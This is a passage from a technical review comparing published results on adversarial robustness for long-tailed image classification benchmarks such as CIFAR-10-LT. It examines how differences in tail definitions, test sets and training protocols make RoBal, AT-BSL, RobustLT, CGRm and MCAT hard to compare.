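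## How far the published results can be compared

Nearly every paper on long-tailed adversarial training reports results on CIFAR-10-LT with a perturbation budget of 8/255, tested with 20-step PGD, AutoAttack or both. The results still aren't directly comparable, because the papers train their networks differently, define "tail" differently, and sometimes test on different mixtures of classes. These differences can change a result by more than most new methods improve it.

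| Method | Main imbalance ratio | Main network | Epoch tested | Test set | Tail on CIFAR-10-LT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBal (2021) | 50 | WideResNet-34-10 | Last | Balanced | No tail average |
| Self-distillation (2025) | 50 | ResNet-18 | Best and last | Balanced | Trucks only |
| TAET (2025) | 10 | ResNet-18 | Last | Long-tailed | Classes listed singly |
| RobustLT (2026) | 50 | WideResNet-28-10 | Unclear | Balanced | Eight rarest classes |
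| MCAT (2026) | 100 | ResNet-18 | Unclear | Apparently long-tailed | Undefined |
| CGRm (2026) | 50 | Three, including WideResNet-28-10 | Unclear | Balanced | Eight rarest classes |

RobustLT and CGRm look the most alike in this table, but they rank the older methods differently. *Taming the Long Tail* keeps each base method's original learning-rate schedule, batch size and attack settings, and adds AutoAugment to AT-BSL. Zhao and colleagues trained every model for 110 epochs with ten-step attacks. Under AutoAttack, on the same network and at the same imbalance ratio, AT-BSL beats RoBal by 34.57% to 28.92% in *Taming the Long Tail*, while RoBal beats AT-BSL by 32.29% to 29.64% in Zhao and colleagues' paper.

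Reporting each method's "best" epoch doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either, because which epoch is best depends on the attack used to select it. Cho and colleagues selected theirs by PGD accuracy. On CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 50, AT-BSL's best epoch had 30.06% clean accuracy and 10.91% accuracy under AutoAttack, but its last epoch was better on both measures, at 36.46% and 11.21%.

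### What counts as the tail

RobustLT and CGRm define the tail as the 80% of classes with the fewest images. On CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 50, that means eight classes, ranging from birds, with 2,096 training images, to trucks, with 100, and together holding 41% of the training data. Cho and colleagues count only trucks on CIFAR-10-LT, the last 10 classes on CIFAR-100-LT and the last 20 of 200 on Tiny-ImageNet-LT. At a ratio of 10, their CIFAR-100-LT tail classes have between 50 and about 62 training images, while the 80% rule includes classes with up to 314.

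The next table gives tail accuracy under PGD for the same training methods on ResNet-18, at a ratio of 50. The first column of figures comes from Cho and colleagues' best epochs and the second from Zhao and colleagues:

| Training method | Trucks only | Eight rarest classes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 1.0 | 13.19 |
| TRADES | 0.8 | 16.66 |
| AT-BSL | 22.0 | 22.75 |
| REAT | 29.1 | 21.91 |
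| RoBal | 33.1 | 26.71 |

For plain adversarial training, the second column reports the less robust of the two networks, with 26.28% PGD accuracy over all ten classes compared with 29.30%. Its figure in the table is nevertheless 13 times as high. Its PGD accuracy on aeroplanes and cars works out at 78.6%. If the other network was equally robust on those two classes, it would average about 17% on the eight tail classes, even though it classified only 1% of attacked trucks correctly.

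The difference between the two definitions is reversed for REAT and RoBal, so there is no fixed conversion between them. Once a method has corrected most of the bias against rare classes, trucks score higher than the eight-class average, which includes cats and other difficult animals. The choice of definition also affects how large a gain appears. Balanced softmax adds 21 points to plain adversarial training on trucks, but fewer than 10 when averaged over the eight classes.

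On CIFAR-100-LT, even the ranking of methods changes between papers. In Cho and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-18, RoBal's tail accuracy under PGD was 8.0%, barely above the 7.7% for plain adversarial training and well below AT-BSL's 12.4%. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments it was 18.10%, higher than for AT-BSL, REAT and TAET. Cho and colleagues also plotted robustness for ten groups of ten classes, and RoBal was strong on the most common group and weakest on the rarest. Averaging over a tail of 80 classes would mostly hide that weakness, but the two papers may also have run RoBal with different settings.

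Average accuracy over eight classes is less noisy than accuracy on one class, and it depends less on trucks being easy to classify. But it is a poor test of whether a model fails on its rarest class, so a paper that reports it should also give the accuracy for each class.

### Two datasets called Tiny-ImageNet-LT

*Taming the Long Tail* uses the first 20 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, while Zhao and colleagues use all 200. Both remove training images to reach an imbalance ratio of 10, which leaves about 4,000 in the first case and 39,000 in the second.

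With WideResNet-28-10 and plain adversarial training, tail accuracy under PGD is 14.04% on the 20-class version and 8.43% on the 200-class version. Random guessing would score 5% and 0.5% respectively, so tail accuracy is less than three times the guessing rate with 20 classes and about 17 times with 200.

Results on the small version are also noisy. It has 50 test images per class, or 800 for the tail, so a tail accuracy near 14% has a standard error of about 1.2 points from the choice of test images alone. Methods tested on the same images share some of that error, but a lead of a few tenths of a point is still weak evidence that one method is better. Li and colleagues used a third version in their REAT experiments, with an imbalance ratio of 100 and a perturbation budget of 2/255, so their much higher robust accuracy can't be compared with results on either of the other two.

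### Five measurements of RoBal

RoBal is the oldest method in the field, and most later papers include it as a baseline. These are its results under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 50, next to plain adversarial training in the same paper:

| Paper | Network | Plain | RoBal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBal | WideResNet-34-10 | 28.15 | 32.04 | +3.9 |
| AT-BSL | WideResNet-34-10 | 27.07 | 30.49 | +3.4 |
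| Self-distillation | WideResNet-34-10 | 29.43 | 25.72 | −3.7 |
| RobustLT | WideResNet-28-10 | 26.15 | 28.92 | +2.8 |
| CGRm | WideResNet-28-10 | 28.90 | 32.29 | +3.4 |

RoBal adds about three or four points in four of the five papers, but in the fifth, *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, it does worse than no remedy. One possible reason is that Cho and colleagues chose the epoch by PGD accuracy, which overstates robustness because of RoBal's small logits. However, Yue and colleagues chose their epoch the same way for the AT-BSL paper and did not see the drop.

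Self-distillation's lead over RoBal depends on which RoBal result is used. On the larger network, self-distillation reached 35.97%, 10.3 points above RoBal in the same experiments. Its lead would be only 3.9 points over the 32.04% that Wu and colleagues originally reported for RoBal. That comparison is also imperfect, because their figure comes from the last epoch of a different training schedule.

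Absolute scores vary more from paper to paper than the differences between methods do. RoBal's accuracy varies by 6.3 points among the three papers that used WideResNet-34-10 and by 3.4 points between the two that used WideResNet-28-10. A gap of two or three points between methods whose scores come from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### MCAT's unusually high baselines

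At an imbalance ratio of 100 on CIFAR-10-LT, Xian and colleagues report 83.20% clean accuracy and 45.20% under AutoAttack for plain adversarial training. On larger networks, Wu and colleagues measured 56.72% and 25.97%, and *Taming the Long Tail* reports 51.01% clean accuracy. Xian and colleagues' baseline is closer to results on full CIFAR-10, where Mądry and colleagues' network had 87.3% clean accuracy and 44.04% under AutoAttack.

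A long-tailed test set could explain much of the difference. If the test set had the same proportions as the training set, aeroplanes and cars would make up 64% of it. A network that correctly classified 95% of the images in those two classes would need only 62% accuracy on the other eight to reach 83% overall. In the TAET experiments, AT-BSL's ordinary accuracy under AutoAttack was similarly high on the long-tailed test set, at 45.78%.

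MCAT's clean and robust results on CIFAR-100-LT both suggest that the test set is imbalanced. Its ordinary clean accuracy is 62.30%, while its balanced clean accuracy is 51.80%.

However, the balanced figures are also high. At a ratio of 100, Xian and colleagues report a balanced robustness of 23.10% under AutoAttack for self-distillation. Cho and colleagues, who developed the method, measured 13.58% with the same type of network on a balanced test set, at the easier ratio of 50. An imbalanced test set can't explain the gap, because balanced robustness already gives each class equal weight. Different training settings could contribute, as MCAT's protocol lists 200 epochs and class-uniform sampling. But an effect of about ten points would be surprisingly large, especially since Wu and colleagues found that resampling throughout training reduced robustness.

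The appendix to MCAT lists the sampling method and the number of epochs but does not define the test distribution or the tail. Other methods also have conflicting scores. On CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, the four methods that appear in both the main text and the appendix all have overall accuracy under AutoAttack 3.1 to 3.9 points lower in the appendix, but tail accuracy is identical for the three older methods. As the imbalance ratio rises from 10 to 100, AT-BSL's overall accuracy falls from 32.90% to 27.30% in the appendix, whereas it rose on TAET's long-tailed test sets.

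Xian and colleagues have released their code, and the part that builds the datasets should show which images they tested on. Until someone has checked it, MCAT's scores can be compared only with other scores in the same table. MCAT's lead over self-distillation is similar in both versions of the comparison, at 3.1 points in the main text and 3.4 in the appendix, but neither figure shows how MCAT would perform on the usual balanced test set.

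### How much methods have gained since 2021

Zhao and colleagues reran several older methods on one network, WideResNet-28-10, which makes their results the most direct comparison of RoBal with methods from 2026. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack over all classes, followed by accuracy on the 80% tail. Imbalance ratios are 50 for CIFAR-10-LT and 10 for the other two datasets:

| Method | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT | Tiny-ImageNet-LT |
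|---|---|---|---|
| RoBal | 32.29 / 24.53 | 17.99 / 17.66 | 12.06 / 11.29 |
| AT-BSL | 29.64 / 22.59 | 17.34 / 16.56 | 13.30 / 11.96 |
| AWP alone | 29.15 / 14.78 | 20.67 / 18.01 | 11.23 / 8.34 |
| Plain training with CGRm | 33.01 / 25.09 | 17.25 / 17.03 | 13.45 / 12.29 |
| AWP with RobustLT | 35.01 / 24.70 | 21.50 / 19.23 | 15.46 / 12.15 |
| AWP with CGRm | 37.37 / 30.55 | 22.02 / 21.83 | 16.24 / 14.90 |

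Plain training with CGRm has about the same tail accuracy as RoBal. The clear improvement comes from AWP with CGRm, whose tail accuracy is 3.6 to 6.0 points higher than RoBal's.

Some of that progress comes from AWP, which dates from 2020. On CIFAR-100-LT, AWP was more robust than RoBal both overall and on the tail, although it does not adjust for class size. AWP alone accounts for 2.7 of the 4.0 points by which AWP with CGRm beats RoBal over all classes. On CIFAR-10-LT, where the imbalance is stronger, AWP alone did very badly on the tail, and the correction for class size mattered much more.

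Some of the rerun's accuracies are higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, so the two sets of results probably come from different networks. In its PGD results for Tiny-ImageNet-LT, all four figures for AT-BSL are identical to those for plain training with RobustLT, which looks like a copying error.

The effect of RobustLT on AWP is also inconsistent. Under PGD, tail accuracy on CIFAR-10-LT rose from 17.77% to 27.06% with a ResNet, but fell from 18.50% to 18.05% with PreActResNet, a close variant that orders the operations in each block differently. Adding RobustLT to AWP raised overall accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.1 points in *Taming the Long Tail*, but by 5.9 points in the rerun on the same network. Zhao and colleagues give no standard deviations, so it is hard to tell how much of this variation is due to chance.

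Besides attributing RoBal's margins to confusions during training, Zhao and colleagues give a formula for its loss that omits the cosine logits and the consistency term. The mistake is probably only in the description, because the rerun's 72.50% clean accuracy and 32.29% under AutoAttack are close to the original 74.51% and 32.04%. If the rerun did follow the formula, its RoBal results belong to a different method.

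The rerun leaves out self-distillation, and its AT-BSL baseline appears to have no augmentation. *Taming the Long Tail* reports 37.49% overall and 30.70% on the tail for AT-BSL with AutoAugment and RobustLT, using the same network, imbalance ratio and definition of the tail as the rerun. These figures nearly match CGRm's best. RoBal and plain adversarial training both scored about three points lower in that paper than in the rerun, so AT-BSL with RobustLT might well beat CGRm if both were tested in the same experiment.

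### Tests beyond thinned CIFAR images

ImageNet-LT has more classes and larger images than the CIFAR benchmarks, but it was also made by removing images from a larger dataset. On ImageNet-LT, RoBal gained 4.4 points of clean accuracy and 3.1 points of accuracy under PGD. Accuracy under PGD can overstate RoBal's robustness.

*Taming the Long Tail* uses the same name for a much smaller dataset, consisting of the first 20 classes of ImageNet at 64 pixels square, with an imbalance ratio of 50. The base method was AT-BSL, and the figures are under PGD:

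| Network | Method | Clean | All classes | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | AT-BSL | 44.03 | 22.63 | 22.67 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | With RobustLT | 45.03 | 23.43 | 23.58 |
| DeiT-S | AT-BSL | 25.73 | 16.30 | 17.25 |
| DeiT-S | With RobustLT | 32.73 | 18.73 | 17.50 |

On the wide network, AT-BSL was already as robust on the tail as on the common classes, so RobustLT had little imbalance to correct. On DeiT-S, a vision transformer, RobustLT raised tail accuracy by only 0.25 points, well within the variation between runs. Judging from the averages, accuracy on the four largest classes rose from about 12.5% to 23.7%. RobustLT trains those classes with smaller perturbations, and on CIFAR-10-LT it had made the common classes less robust.

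DeiT-S is also the only pretrained network in these comparisons. It may already have learned what trucks look like, so it should depend less on the 100 truck images in CIFAR-10-LT. With AT-BSL on that dataset, it was still less accurate than ResNet-18, at 58.30% against 72.86% on clean images and 33.46% against 38.38% under PGD. These results don't show that pretraining was unhelpful, because transformers and convolutional networks differ in many other ways. Training DeiT-S from random weights as well would have shown what pretraining contributed.

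In naturally imbalanced data, the few examples of a rare class may not be typical of that class. Thinning avoids this problem because researchers delete images at random, so the 100 truck images that remain are still typical of the trucks in the test set, as balanced softmax assumes. Photographs of a rare disease, however, might all come from one clinic or one camera. A network could then learn features of the clinic or camera instead of the disease, and correcting for class size would not prevent this.

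The TAET experiments on DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images, are a first step towards such data. TAET's balanced robustness was 0.7 points higher than AT-BSL's, but the rarest of the seven categories has only 23 test images, so a different result on one of them changes balanced robustness by 0.6 points.
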